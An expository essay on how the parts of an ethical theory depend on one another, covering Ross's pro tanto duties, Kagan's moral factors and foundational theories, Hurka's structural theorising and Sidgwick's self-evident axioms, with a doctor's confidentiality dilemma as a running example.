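# Foundations, derived principles and applied judgements: how the parts of an ethical theory depend on one another

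## The parts of an ethical theory and four ways they can depend on one another

An ethical theory is a systematic account of what people ought to do and why. Its statements usually range from very general to very specific. The most general cover every possible act, such as the claim that an act is right if and only if no alternative would have better consequences. The most specific are verdicts on one act by one person on one occasion. Between them are rules about matters such as lying, promises and medical secrets. Philosophers often say that the narrower statements "follow from" or "rest on" the broader ones, but these phrases can refer to several different relations. Two people who disagree about whether ethics has foundations may therefore have different relations in mind.

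### Metaethics, normative ethics and applied ethics

Philosophers commonly divide the study of morality into three fields, which McPherson and Plunkett introduce with sample questions in *The Nature and Explanatory Ambitions of Metaethics*. Applied ethics covers questions such as how much one should give to charity and whether assisted suicide is permissible. Normative ethics includes the questions of whether it is always permissible to promote the best outcome and whether an act's actual or expected outcomes bear on its rightness. Metaethics covers questions about morality itself, such as whether there are ethical facts, whether armchair reflection can provide knowledge of them, and what a speaker is doing when they say "Killing innocents is wrong".

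The history of ethics suggests that we can't deduce a normative theory from a metaethical position and then deduce answers about charity and assisted suicide from that theory. George Berkeley, John Stuart Mill, G. E. Moore and R. M. Hare all accepted some form of utilitarianism, the view that right acts are those that produce the most happiness or other good, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* points out that their metaethical positions were radically different. Similarly, two equally committed utilitarians can disagree about eating meat because, for example, they disagree about what animals feel.

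Some metaethical and normative views are still often held together. Metaethical naturalists, who take moral properties to be part of the natural world, have mostly been utilitarians. Some philosophers also reject the separation between metaethics and normative ethics. Matthew Kramer has argued that belief in the objectivity of ethics is itself a moral view, because most of the reasons for insisting on it are ethical. But two views can often be held together without one following from the other, and even Kramer's argument would not show which normative theory to accept.

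Kagan writes in *Preliminaries* that almost everyone agrees there is no sharp line between normative and applied ethics, but that many philosophers have thought a sharp logical distinction separates normative ethics from metaethics. McPherson and Plunkett regard as simply false the idea that metaethics is deeper or more important than the other fields, and they find philosophically deep issues at the very applied end of ethics.

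### The main theories

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences overall. Utilitarianism is its best-known form. In some versions, only pleasure or happiness makes consequences good, while in others, such as Moore's, several kinds of good do.

Rule consequentialists judge rules by their consequences, and acts by the rules. On a common formulation, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule consequentialist can therefore condemn breaking a promise even when doing so did slightly more good than harm.

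According to deontological theories, whether an act is right or wrong does not depend only on how good its outcomes are. Immanuel Kant held that morality requires people to respect the rational nature of others, and he concluded that lying is always wrong, though many other deontologists allow exceptions.

Contractarianism holds that the correct moral principles are those that suitably placed people would agree to. In some versions, these people bargain for their own advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) describes T. M. Scanlon's version, usually called contractualism, as the view that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that rational persons could not reasonably reject.

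The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that Kant and the utilitarians had both made morality too simple. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, offered a list of duties, each resting on a different kind of fact:

- fidelity, the duty to keep promises, including implicit ones;
- reparation, the duty to make up for one's own earlier wrongs;
- gratitude, the duty to return services that others have done one;
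- justice, the duty to prevent or upset a distribution of happiness that does not match people's merit;
- beneficence, the duty to improve the condition of others;
- self-improvement, the duty to improve one's own virtue or intelligence;
- non-maleficence, the duty not to injure others, which Ross thought more stringent than beneficence.

He did not claim that the list was complete or final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) finds five basic duties in his work as a whole. These include beneficence, understood as a duty to maximise the general good, but not separate duties of justice or self-improvement.

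Ross called these prima facie duties and apologised for the phrase, because it suggests that they only appear to be duties at first. Philosophers now more often say "pro tanto", meaning "to that extent". A pro tanto duty is a real consideration in favour of an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and can prevent a serious accident only by missing the appointment. Ross thinks this person should prevent the accident. The promise still counts, but less than preventing the accident does. What the person ought to do on the whole, which Ross calls duty proper, depends on all the morally significant features of the act together.

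An act consequentialist can agree about the accident, so Ross needed a case on which he and the consequentialist would disagree. In his example, keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, and another act would produce 1,001 units for B, who has been promised nothing. All other effects are equal. The act consequentialist must favour B, but Ross thinks that on reflection we do not find this self-evident at all. The usual reply is that the other effects are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens general trust, a gain of *x*, and breaking one weakens it, a loss of *y*. Keeping the promise then yields 1,000 + *x*, and breaking it yields 1,001 − *y*. Ross answers by raising the benefit to B to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is as small as one likes. After the loss of trust, breaking the promise yields 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is better by *z*, so the consequentialist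 must again favour breaking it. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. He thinks the duty remains even though no one's trust is at stake.

The arithmetic is sound, but it will persuade only readers who share the conviction about promises. Ross admits that he cannot prove that conviction and can only ask doubters to reflect again. A rule consequentialist can also accept the calculation, because it concerns the effects of one act rather than those of a general rule. Ross's theory also has a disadvantage, since a list of separate duties is less simple than a single principle, and philosophers ordinarily want theories to be simple. Ross thought it more important that a theory fit the facts. His list also may not compete with all the other theories just described. A contractarian, for example, might accept every item on it and offer to explain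 why the items belong there. Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, accordingly treats the work on such factors as a separate level of theory.

### Principles, axioms and what people derive from them

A principle is a general statement that connects a kind of act with a moral status. The status may be overall ("lying is always wrong") or pro tanto ("that an act is a lie always counts against it"). Philosophers used to write principles as bare generalisations, such as "necessarily, any act with feature F is wrong". Väyrynen observes in *Varieties of Normative Explanation* that they now more often include a "because", so that the principle also identifies F as what makes the act wrong.

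An axiom is a statement that a system assumes without deriving it. Some people adopt an axiom because they think it is self-evident, as Ross thought the duties in his theory were. He compared them to the axioms of mathematics, meaning that a mature person who has thought about them enough needs no proof of them, though they may be far from obvious to a child. Other people assume an axiom only to find out what follows from it, and they need not believe it.

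A derived principle is one that someone accepts because it follows from other principles, usually together with facts. Ross, for example, derives the duty not to lie from two basic duties. He thinks a lie is, pro tanto, an injury to another person, so it breaches the duty of non-maleficence. He also thinks anyone who enters a conversation implicitly undertakes to convey his real opinions, so a lie breaches the duty of fidelity. Both derivations depend on a claim about what lies or conversations are like. People playing a bluffing game don't undertake to convey their real opinions, so the derivation from fidelity doesn't apply to them. Ross similarly derives the duty to obey the law from gratitude, fidelity and beneficence.

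A mid-level principle, such as respect for confidentiality, is more general than a verdict on a case and less general than a moral theory. The term describes only how general the principle is. A rule consequentialist may derive respect for confidentiality from a claim about good consequences, while a hospital committee whose members share no moral theory may adopt the same principle without deriving it from anything.

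### Four things that "based on" can mean

Väyrynen gives the example of Kim, who was wrong to arrive late because she had promised to be on time. Let P stand for a principle or a fact about promises and Q for a verdict on Kim. Someone who says Q is based on P may mean any of the following.

1. Logical: P entails Q, so that if P is true, Q cannot be false. "Breaking a promise always counts against an act" and "Kim broke a promise by arriving late" together entail that something counts against what Kim did.
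2. Epistemic: P gives someone reason to believe Q. A friend who hears only that Kim broke a promise has some reason to believe that she acted wrongly, although she may have stopped to help at an accident.
3. Explanatory: P makes Q true. Kim's lateness was wrong in virtue of her promise. This "making" is not causal, since the promise did not bring about the wrongness in the way that a spark brings about a fire.
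4. Practical: someone consults P in order to decide about Q. Kim, looking at the clock, reminds herself that she promised, and runs.

These relations often hold together, so people seldom notice that they are distinct. The difference is clearest when a belief about a particular case is evidence for a principle. Kagan (1998) says in *Shelly Kagan on How We Should Live* that a person who burned a child alive simply because he enjoyed the sight would be acting immorally, and hardly anyone doubts this. Someone who is sure of this verdict has some reason to accept the principle that it is wrong to cause great suffering for amusement. But the verdict does not make the principle true. If anything, the principle explains the verdict, since the act is wrong because it is a case of causing great suffering for amusement. Similarly, a doctor may infer an infection from a fever, although the infection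 explains the fever.

This is not viciously circular, because support and explanation are different relations. It would be circular only if the doctor's sole reason for believing in the fever were her belief in the infection, or if someone's sole reason for condemning the burning were the principle that this judgement was supposed to support. Philosophers routinely argue this way, claiming that one principle explains a set of verdicts better than its rivals do. Ross thought that people also acquire moral knowledge in this order, first seeing that it is pro tanto right to keep one particular promise, then another, and only later grasping by reflection that this is true of any promise by its nature.

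One claim can also entail another without explaining it. Suppose an act is right if and only if it maximises happiness. Väyrynen notes that we can then deduce that an act is right from the fact that it maximises happiness, and vice versa, but the explanation does not run both ways, since an act does not maximise happiness because it is right. In another of his examples, God necessarily commands exactly the acts that maximise happiness. Being commanded by God and maximising happiness would then coincide in every possible case, but it would still be a real question which of them makes an act right.

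Explanation can also occur without entailment, at least on Ross's view. An act that keeps a promise is pro tanto right whatever else is true of it. But the act may also injure someone, and no principle on Ross's list fixes how serious an injury must be to outweigh a given promise. So the promise can help to make the act right even though nobody can deduce from the list that it is right. Ross compares this to judging a poem, whose overall beauty nobody calculates from its separate merits and defects.

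An entailment also does not settle what anyone should believe. If a theory entails a verdict, a person may accept the verdict because of the theory, or may find the verdict unbelievable and give up the theory, as Ross did with the 1,001 units.

As for the practical relation, a theory can be true without being a good guide to making decisions. Many consequentialists think that people who constantly calculate consequences produce worse outcomes than people who follow simple rules. They therefore separate the criterion of rightness (what makes acts right) from the decision procedure (how an agent decides).

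### A patient's threat and a doctor's promise

A patient tells his doctor that he means to seriously harm a person he names. The doctor has promised to keep what he tells her confidential. She can keep the promise, or she can break it and warn someone.

Something similar has happened. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff. According to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's case summary, *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California 1976*, her parents alleged that he had told a university psychologist two months earlier that he intended to kill her, that the campus police briefly detained him on the psychologist's advice, and that nobody warned Tarasoff. The judges divided over the Supreme Court of California's decision, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), which was about legal liability. The moral question about the doctor is separate, and the facts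 of her case are simpler.

Philosophers with different theories would look for different things in this case. An act consequentialist wants to know how likely the attack is, whether a warning would prevent it, and how the warning would affect the patient and other patients' trust. A rule consequentialist compares general rules of medical secrecy, with and without an exception for threats, and a contractarian asks which of those rules people in the positions of patient, doctor and possible victim could accept. On Ross's list, the promise falls under fidelity. The threatened harm is harder to classify because the patient would cause it, so giving a warning seems to fall under beneficence rather than the more stringent duty of non-maleficence. Someone who thinks the doctor would take part in the injury by staying silent will classify it differently.

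A colleague might tell the doctor that she must keep silent, and that this duty is "based on" respect for confidentiality. If he means that the principle entails the verdict, he needs a principle with no exception for threats of this kind. If he means only that the principle gives her some reason to believe that she should keep silent, then a strong conviction that the named person deserves a warning is a reason on the other side, and possibly a reason to revise the principle. If he means that confidentiality is what makes silence right, he still has to show that the promise outweighs the danger. Or he may be recommending that she consult the principle instead of trying to work all this out herself, because he thinks a doctor who has just heard such a threat is badly placed to do so.

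## Moral factors and the theories that explain them

Two colleagues of the doctor might agree that her promise is a reason for silence but disagree about how heavily it weighs against the danger to the person the patient named. They might also disagree about why promises matter at all. One might think they matter because reasonable people would agree to a rule about keeping them, and the other because such a rule does good. Kagan argues that philosophers tend to confuse these two kinds of disagreement. He thinks that utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory, which textbooks present as rivals, usually answer three different questions, so someone could in principle accept all three.

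### Factors

A factor, in Kagan's sense, is a feature that helps to make an act right or wrong, whether or not anyone thinks about it when deciding. In his example, someone is drowning and a bystander can reach her only by boat. One factor is that rowing out would save her life. If the only boat belongs to somebody else, taking it violates his property rights, which is another factor. If the drowning person is the bystander's wife, he may owe her more than he owes a stranger. Kagan sorts the factors that people commonly find plausible into four groups:

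- good results, which include people's well-being and perhaps also how equally they share it, or the existence of beauty and knowledge;
- general constraints, such as the prohibition on harming people, which hold even when breaking them would have better results overall;
- special obligations, which people have because of their own history and circumstances, such as obligations to keep their promises and to look after their children;
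- options, which are permissions to pursue one's own projects even when one could do more good in some other way.

He doesn't think this is the only possible classification, and he doubts that constraints and special obligations are deeply different. He leaves out rights because someone who claims a right may be referring to a constraint, a special obligation, an option or a mixture of these.

Most of Ross's list fits into these groups. Fidelity, reparation and gratitude are special obligations, non-maleficence is a constraint, and beneficence is about good results. But the list does not allow for options. Hurka points out in *On Normative Ethics* that Ross held we must maximise the good impartially whenever no other duty applies, which is more than most people think morality requires.

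Philosophers who study moral factors have to decide which factors count, exactly what each one covers, and which takes priority when they conflict. Much of this work remains even after everyone has accepted a factor. People who accept a constraint against harming still disagree about whether it forbids only doing harm or also allowing it, and about whether giving offence or invading someone's privacy is a harm. They also disagree about its threshold, meaning how much good must be at stake before one may harm an innocent person. Absolutists think no amount is enough. Others would make an exception to prevent a nuclear war, and in principle someone could set the threshold as low as five lives. Kagan thinks anyone who wants to capture our ordinary beliefs will set it very high.

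Options raise the same problem of trade-offs. Most people think they may spend their income on their family instead of on famine relief, but nobody thinks they may kill someone to provide their family with a similar income. So the cost to the agent seems to outweigh good results in some cases, and the constraint against killing seems to outweigh that cost. Philosophers can find these patterns by comparing judgements about imagined cases, without first deciding why the factors matter.

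### Foundational theories and focal points

A foundational theory tries to explain why moral factors matter. Kagan describes it as a device that generates a list of factors and thereby explains them. A contractarian holds that the correct factors are those rational bargainers would choose, given certain motives and a certain amount of information. An ideal observer theorist thinks they are those a fully informed and impartially benevolent observer would endorse. A foundational consequentialist explains them by the overall good, and a foundational egoist by the agent's own good. Kagan's *Normative ethics* (1998) divides the whole subject this way, surveying the factors in its first half and the theories that explain them in its second.

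These theories are foundational because they explain the factors. Kagan does not think we are more certain of the theories than of the factors, and he thinks a plausible list of factors also supports the theory that generates it.

Such a theory, if worked out completely, would accomplish all three tasks, including settling the trade-offs. Kagan admits that philosophers almost never work one out completely. Often they only hint at how their theory would yield the factors they already accept.

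The device also needs something to evaluate, which Kagan calls the primary evaluative focal point. An ideal observer, for example, might evaluate individual acts, in which case an act is right if the observer would approve of it. Or the observer might evaluate rules, in which case an act is right if it conforms to the rules the observer favours. Motives, character traits and institutions can also be focal points. A motive consequentialist asks which motives would have the best results, and then whether a person with those motives would perform the act.

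Kagan suggests that virtue theorists are best understood as sharing a claim about focal points, that we should evaluate virtues first and acts only by way of them. So someone could in principle combine virtue theory with a contractarian device and with the utilitarian claim that well-being is the only moral factor. He concedes that the combination might prove incoherent once someone filled in the details.

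Separating the device from the focal point also reveals theories that philosophers have mostly overlooked. Egoists usually evaluate acts, so the only factor they can recognise is the agent's own well-being. A rule egoist instead thinks that an act is right if it conforms to the rules that the agent would benefit most from following. Those rules might well require him to keep his promises, since people who break promises soon find that nobody will deal with them. Kagan considers rule egoism much more promising than act egoism.

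One can also evaluate acts, rules, motives and everything else directly, without making any of them primary. Consequentialists still disagree about which approach to take. Portmore, in *Foundational Consequentialism and Its Primary Evaluative Focal Point*, argues that they should not treat acts, rules or virtues as primary, or even everything at once.

### Rule consequentialism on two levels

A rule consequentialist uses the overall good as the device and rules as the focal point. Suppose she compares three rules for doctors: never reveal a patient's secrets, reveal them only to prevent serious harm to someone, or reveal them whenever this would do more good than harm. Suppose also that patients would stop confiding in doctors who revealed secrets whenever it seemed beneficial, and that some people would be killed if doctors never revealed any. The rule with an exception for serious harm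 would then have the best results, and it would allow the doctor to warn the person her patient has threatened.

Now suppose another patient tells the doctor about an affair, and telling the patient's wife would do slightly more good than harm on this occasion. A rule consequentialist thinks the doctor must say nothing, because the best rule has no exception for affairs. Confidentiality therefore counts against telling, despite the slightly better results. As in Ross's case of the 1,001 units, an act consequentialist gives confidentiality no further weight once the calculation includes the effects on trust.

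Kagan concludes that rule consequentialists are consequentialists at the foundational level and deontologists at the level of factors. He finds it harder to define deontology at the foundational level. He considers the idea that such a theory selects factors for their "intrinsic" features, but he can't see in what sense a contractarian does that. He settles for a negative definition, on which a foundational theory is deontological if it does not appeal solely to promoting the good, whether the overall good or the agent's own.

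Some philosophers doubt that rule consequentialism is a stable position. If we judge rules by the results of acting on them, the best rule may be "do whatever has the best results", in which case rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. The example of the doctors avoids this only because we count what happens when patients know which rule their doctors accept, as well as the effects of the disclosures. Kagan does not settle the matter, but he suggests asking whether the rule versions of other foundational theories collapse in the same way.

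### How the levels vary independently

The table shows how the factors can change with the device or with the focal point.

| Device | Focal point | Factors that result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall good | Acts | Good results only |
| Overall good | Rules | Apparently several, including constraints and special obligations |
| Agent's own good | Acts | The agent's well-being only |
| Agent's own good | Rules | Possibly many of the familiar ones |
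| Agreement among bargainers | Rules | Usually several, but in some versions good results only |

A rule consequentialist and a contractarian may accept the same list of moral factors for different reasons, so we can't infer a person's foundational theory from her list. We also can't infer her list from only the name of her theory, because two contractarians may disagree about what the bargainers would choose and so accept different lists.

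Most people are pluralists about factors, meaning they think more than one factor has weight in its own right. They can still think that a single foundational theory explains all of them. But someone can also be a pluralist about foundations, for example by appealing to agreement to explain special obligations, and to an ideal observer to explain constraints. Kagan compares the result to a patchwork, though he adds that some deeper theory might explain why each of these devices applies where it does.

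One foundational theory can also rest on another. In Kagan's example, egoism generates contractarianism, which generates rule consequentialism, which generates the factors. Kagan doesn't fill in the steps, but an egoist might reason that they will do best under terms that others also accept. Bargainers who don't know what position they will occupy might then agree to whichever rules have the best results overall, and those rules might give weight to promises.

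Each of these steps needs a further assumption, and each could fail. A tyrant may do better without any agreement, and cautious bargainers may prefer rules that protect whoever ends up worst off. A philosopher could also accept the lower part of the stack and reject egoism.

### Ross's list without a foundation

Kagan thinks that a satisfying account of why the factors matter will inevitably need a foundational theory. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, saw no reason to expect that every duty is a duty for the same reason. When he asked what made him sure he had a duty, the answer was in one case that he had made a promise and in another that he had wronged someone, and he could not reduce either to the other. He left open the possibility of a common basis, writing that if further reflection discovered a perfect logical basis for his list, "so much the better".

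Ross's Oxford contemporary H. W. B. Joseph objected that our obligations are not an unrelated heap. McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, replies that Ross was trying to reduce the many duties of ordinary morality to as few as possible. Ross's list does not need a separate duty to pay debts, for example, because someone who owes a debt has at least implicitly promised to repay it. The duty to honour one's parents may likewise derive from gratitude, in which case a child who received nothing from its parents has no such duty. Critics can argue for a shorter list by showing that one duty is a case of another, or for a longer one by finding a consideration that the listed duties can't account for. A theory with several basic duties can still be a system, as Euclid's geometry is with its five axioms.

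This answers the charge of disorder but not the problem of conflicts, since Ross's duties often conflict and Euclid's axioms never do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher John Rawls complained that a theory with several principles and no reasonable criteria for weighing them is only "half a conception". Ross argued that his main opponents were no better off. Moore recognised several kinds of good, so when he has to choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure, he too can offer only an opinion about which is greater. This argument is good against Moore but weaker against a utilitarian who thinks pleasure is the only good. Ross also doubted, though, that anyone could apply that standard in practice, because our acts have so many effects.

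Ross's list may be compatible with a foundational theory. McNaughton accepts a suggestion by Robert Audi, an American defender of intuitionism, that a principle might be self-evident and also follow from a theory, so that we could know it in two ways. But McNaughton leaves open whether duties that we infer from a single base would still be distinct from one another.

### Hurka's structural theorising

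Thomas Hurka, a Canadian philosopher who admires Ross, thinks that looking for deep foundations is usually a mistake. He prefers "structural theorising", which relates our moral judgements to more abstract principles that use similar concepts. For example, we have stronger duties to our children and friends than to strangers because, in general, we have stronger duties to people who stand in certain special relations to us. This explanation brings several duties under one principle and raises the question of which relations qualify. Hurka acknowledges that it won't persuade anyone who rejects partiality altogether.

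His account of virtue, which he finds in Moore and Ross among others, explains more. It holds that loving what is good is also good, and so is hating what is evil. Benevolence is good because it is love of another person's pleasure, and compassion is good because it is hatred of his pain. Malice is love of another's pain and envy is hatred of his good, so both are evil. Few people would put it this way, but most would recognise the idea, and it has some appeal of its own.

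Foundational theorists object that principles like these are too close to the judgements they are supposed to justify, and they want an explanation in different terms. Rawls, for instance, defended liberty and equality by arguing that rational contractors would choose them. Hurka uses "foundational" more widely than Kagan does, applying it also to attempts to base morality on something outside it, such as the nature of the self or the meanings of moral words. He thinks the two styles differ in degree.

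He thinks foundational arguments rarely succeed, but accepts that philosophers have to examine them individually. For example, he criticizes the neo-Aristotelian view that virtues are the traits a person needs to flourish, where flourishing consists in exercising rationality. If rationality is morally neutral, a malicious person can exercise it as well as a benevolent one. If it includes being guided by true principles such as "promote others' happiness", the argument is circular.

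Hurka also objects that such arguments give the wrong reasons. We should promote another person's happiness because it will make her life better, but the neo-Aristotelian's ultimate reason is that doing so will make our own lives better. Hurka (2014), in *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, finds a similar objection to consequentialism in H. A. Prichard, another Oxford philosopher of Ross's time. Prichard argued that deriving the duty to keep promises from a duty to promote the good replaces it with a different duty instead of explaining it.

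A rule consequentialist could reply that the doctor should keep quiet about the affair because the doctor promised to, and that the good results of a general rule explain only why promises count. Prichard would answer that the doctor's duty is then ultimately a duty about good results. Which of them is right depends on whether the explanation of why a factor matters must also be the reason for the particular act. Kagan's division into levels makes sense only if the two can differ. Prichard's objection seems strongest against egoism, because a person who helps others for the sake of his own flourishing does seem to care about the wrong thing. It is less clear that a person who helps them out of concern for everyone's good makes the same mistake.

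The two sides also disagree about how much needs explaining. Most people think it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to prevent two others from being killed. A structural theorist can describe this constraint precisely as a special duty each of us has not to kill, which differs from a duty to minimise the number of killings. A foundational theorist thinks this leaves out the main thing, which is why anyone should have such a duty if killings are so bad. Hurka worries that people who ask this will neglect the details of what morality requires, or simplify them so as to have less to justify. A rule consequentialist might answer that people would live in fear if everyone accepted a rule that permitted such killings. But if accepting that rule would have slightly better results, she would have to give up the constraint, while a follower of Ross would not.

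## Ethics from self-evident axioms: Sidgwick's attempt

Ross compared his basic duties to the axioms of mathematics, but he did not think anyone could deduce from them what to do when they conflict. Other philosophers have hoped to derive all of ethics from a few truths that nobody could reasonably doubt. If they succeeded, someone who disliked a verdict about lying or charity would have to find a mistake in the reasoning to reject it.

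In the older sense of the word, an axiom is a statement that people can see is true once they understand it. A standard example is that adding equal quantities to equal quantities gives equal totals.

The best-known attempt to write ethics in this way is Baruch Spinoza's *Ethics*, published in 1677, shortly after his death. Spinoza modelled it on Euclid. He begins with eight definitions and seven axioms about matters such as substance and causation, then proves numbered propositions from these and from earlier propositions. Much later he argues that a free person, meaning one who lives by reason, never acts deceitfully, even to save their own life. If it were reasonable for one person to deceive, it would be reasonable for everyone, and people would then do best to agree in words while opposing one another in fact, which he thinks he has already shown to be absurd. A reader who accepts the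 earlier steps has to accept this conclusion too, but the proof is no more certain than its starting points, and many readers have not found Spinoza's account of substance self-evident.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick paid much more attention to the starting points. His main work, *The Methods of Ethics*, came out in 1874 and reached its seventh edition in 1907. It examines three methods that ordinary people mix together when deciding what to do: following accepted moral rules, seeking their own happiness, and seeking everyone's happiness. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, quotes his argument that ethics needs axioms because moral reasoning must have some ultimate premises, which we must know directly since we do not infer them from anything else.

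### Four tests for self-evidence

People can be wrong about what is self-evident, so Sidgwick set four conditions for an axiom:

1. Clarity: its terms are clear and precise.
2. Reflection: it still seems self-evident after careful thought.
3. Consistency: it does not conflict with anything else that seems self-evident.
4. Agreement: nobody denies it whose judgement is as likely to be right as one's own.

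Sidgwick thought the test of reflection especially important in ethics, because we can easily mistake a strong feeling, or an opinion we have heard often enough, for an insight. His example is etiquette. A well-brought-up person seems to see at a glance what is polite, as clearly as he sees what is right. Yet the final authority on politeness is only the custom of polite society, and some of our moral rules may also rest only on custom.

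Hurka points out in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology* that if careful reflection establishes that a proposition is self-evident, the other tests are redundant. He suggests that reflection establishes only that the proposition really does *seem* self-evident to us, much as someone might make sure a line really looks bent before asking whether it is bent. The other tests can still show that the proposition is false.

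The test of agreement works in a similar way. If someone contradicts me and I have no more reason to think he is mistaken than that I am, Sidgwick thinks I should become neutral, at least for a time. I may have such a reason if, for example, I can see that he is biased. Skelton adds that, on this view, only disagreement matters, and agreement is not further evidence for an axiom. Even so, the test fits awkwardly with the older idea that we know an axiom just by understanding it, because someone who has to check what other people think before relying on a proposition does not seem to know it in that way.

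### Why promise-keeping is not an axiom

Among the ordinary moral rules, Sidgwick thought the duty to keep promises the likeliest to be an axiom, because it seemed simpler, more certain and more definite than the others. Nearly everyone accepts it. He then asked exactly which promises it covers, and found that people's answers were much less certain:

- The person who received a promise can release the one who made it. It is hard to say what happens if that person has died or cannot be reached.
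- A promise to do something immoral does not bind, because there was already a duty not to do it.
- A promise does not bind if both sides understood it to depend on a statement that turns out to be false. But people also make unconditional promises because someone has lied to them.
- Circumstances may change so much that keeping the promise has effects nobody foresaw. Some people think it still binds unless the other person gives it up, while others think every promise carries an unspoken condition that circumstances stay much the same.

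The doctor's promise to her patient raises several of these questions. He has not released her from it. She may feel that they both assumed an exception for threats of violence, but he may sincerely deny it. And if she argues that a promise to do something immoral is not binding, she must already know that it would be immoral to keep silent.

Sidgwick drew a general objection from such cases. Almost everyone agrees with the rule while it is vague, but then it fails the test of clarity. Once someone makes it precise, people disagree about it, and it needs so many qualifications that it no longer seems self-evident. He made the same objection to other rules. For instance, we think we owe gratitude, but we are unsure whether to measure it by the size of the benefit or by the effort the giver made.

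Sidgwick concluded that no rule of ordinary morality even looks like a "scientific axiom" when we examine it fairly. He still thought that most of what these rules require is clear enough, and that they may be perfectly adequate for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances.

### Justice, prudence and benevolence

Sidgwick nevertheless thought there were some real axioms. He found them obviously true, though they are too abstract to apply directly to particular cases.

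Sidgwick's axiom of justice is a stricter version of the Golden Rule. The usual wording, "Do to others as you would have them do to you", is inadequate because a person might want someone to join him in wrongdoing and be willing to return the favour. According to the axiom, if it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it cannot be right for A to treat B in that way merely because they are two different people. Some difference in their natures or circumstances must provide a reasonable ground for treating them differently. Sidgwick admits that this only puts the burden of proof on someone who treats others as he would not like them to treat him.

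Sidgwick's axiom of prudence is that a difference in time alone is no reason to care more about one moment of one's life than about another. We may still prefer a pleasure today because tomorrow's is less certain, and a week in ten years' time may matter more than this week if we shall be better able to enjoy it. Sidgwick did not want to rely on the principle that "one ought to aim at one's own good", which is close to a tautology if "good" just means "what one ought to aim at".

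He reached the axiom of benevolence in three steps:

1. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", no individual's good is more important than anyone else's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other.
2. As a rational being, I am bound to aim at good generally, as far as I can achieve it, and not merely at a part of it.
3. Therefore I am morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as my own, except where I judge it to be less, or less certain, or harder for me to bring about.

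Suppose I can have 5 units of some good this year, have 7 next year, or give a stranger 9, and all three outcomes are equally certain. Prudence favours my 7 over my 5, and benevolence favours the stranger's 9 over either. Justice does not settle the choice, because if I keep the 7, it requires only that I accept that the stranger may do the same when our positions are reversed.

Skelton (2008) makes clear in *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions* that the argument depends mainly on step 2. An egoist can accept that his good is no more important than mine from the point of view of the universe, and still hold that each of us has reason to promote only his own. Step 2 rules this out, so the egoist has to reject it. Skelton also thinks the conclusion is misleadingly worded, because someone who cares nothing for his own good could satisfy it by caring nothing for anyone else's. Skelton would restate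 it as a duty to promote the good, regardless of whose good it is.

Sidgwick supported both prudence and benevolence by treating a life as a whole made up of moments, and universal good as a whole made up of individuals' goods. It seems arbitrary to favour one part of a whole over another that is just like it. Hurka replies that all the pleasures and pains in my life also make up a whole, but nobody concludes that I should try to maximise both. We must already know which wholes matter, and an egoist will not agree that the sum of everyone's good is one of them.

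Ordinary people do not seem to accept so demanding a duty either. Sidgwick's explanation was that each of us usually does most good by looking after a few people close to us. He was confident that a "plain man", if asked whether he may pursue his own happiness when this means sacrificing someone else's greater happiness, would say no without hesitation. Hurka points out that Sidgwick had not surveyed anyone, and thinks many people would say yes.

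### From good to happiness

The derivation does not establish what is good. Moore, who valued knowledge as well as pleasure, could accept every step of it and still reject hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Sidgwick saw that to reach utilitarianism he had to interpret "Universal Good" as "Universal Happiness".

John Stuart Mill had argued for utilitarianism from what people desire. He thought that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and so the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick objected that even if a thousand people each desire their own happiness, it does not follow that any of them desires the happiness of all. He thought the axiom of benevolence could supply the missing step. But he also rejected Mill's claim that happiness is the only thing people desire, so he needed a different argument that it is the only thing good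 in itself.

According to Skelton, Sidgwick argued partly from reflection and partly from a comparison of ordinary judgements. He asked readers to consider calmly whether virtue, truth, beauty and freedom would matter if they did nothing for the happiness of any sentient being, and he expected them to conclude that these things would not. Skelton takes this to be a further intuition. He also finds in Sidgwick the intuition that we should prefer more pleasure to less, without which someone might aim at good generally but stop short of the maximum. Together with the axioms of justice and prudence and the two premises of benevolence, these make six intuitions.

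Hedonism is by far the most controversial of them, and it does badly on the test of agreement because, as Sidgwick knew, many serious philosophers rejected it. Skelton grants that Sidgwick showed how a hedonist could make some sense of valuing truth or beauty, but this gives Sidgwick no more reason to suspect a mistake in his opponents' thinking than in his own.

### Did Sidgwick apply a double standard?

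Hurka argues that Sidgwick judged other people's principles more strictly than his own. "You ought to keep your promises" can state either a pro tanto duty or an absolute one, and Hurka thinks Sidgwick usually had the absolute reading in mind when he criticised deontology, because he lacked Ross's concept of a pro tanto duty. He treated a clash between two duties as proof that at least one of them needed an exception. But if I come across an accident on my way to meet a friend, I can consistently say that my promise to meet her counts in favour of going on and that the accident counts in favour of stopping to help.

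Hurka also denies that people simply turn to consequences when the ordinary rules don't settle a question. Sidgwick thought, for example, that the duty to compensate someone we have harmed followed straightforwardly from benevolence. But then it would make no difference whether I gave a benefit to the person I had harmed or an equal one to a stranger, and most people think it does. Sidgwick also complained that we cannot weigh duties against one another precisely. Yet he admitted that he could compare even two of his own pleasures only to a very limited extent, and he did not give up hedonism for that reason.

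Hurka thinks the complaint about vague boundaries is more serious. If I can see directly that it is wrong to harm people, I should presumably also be able to see what counts as harming them, and long arguments about runaway trolleys suggest that I can't. But consequentialists have similar trouble. They disagree about whether to maximise the total good in a population or the average per person, and neither answer is self-evident.

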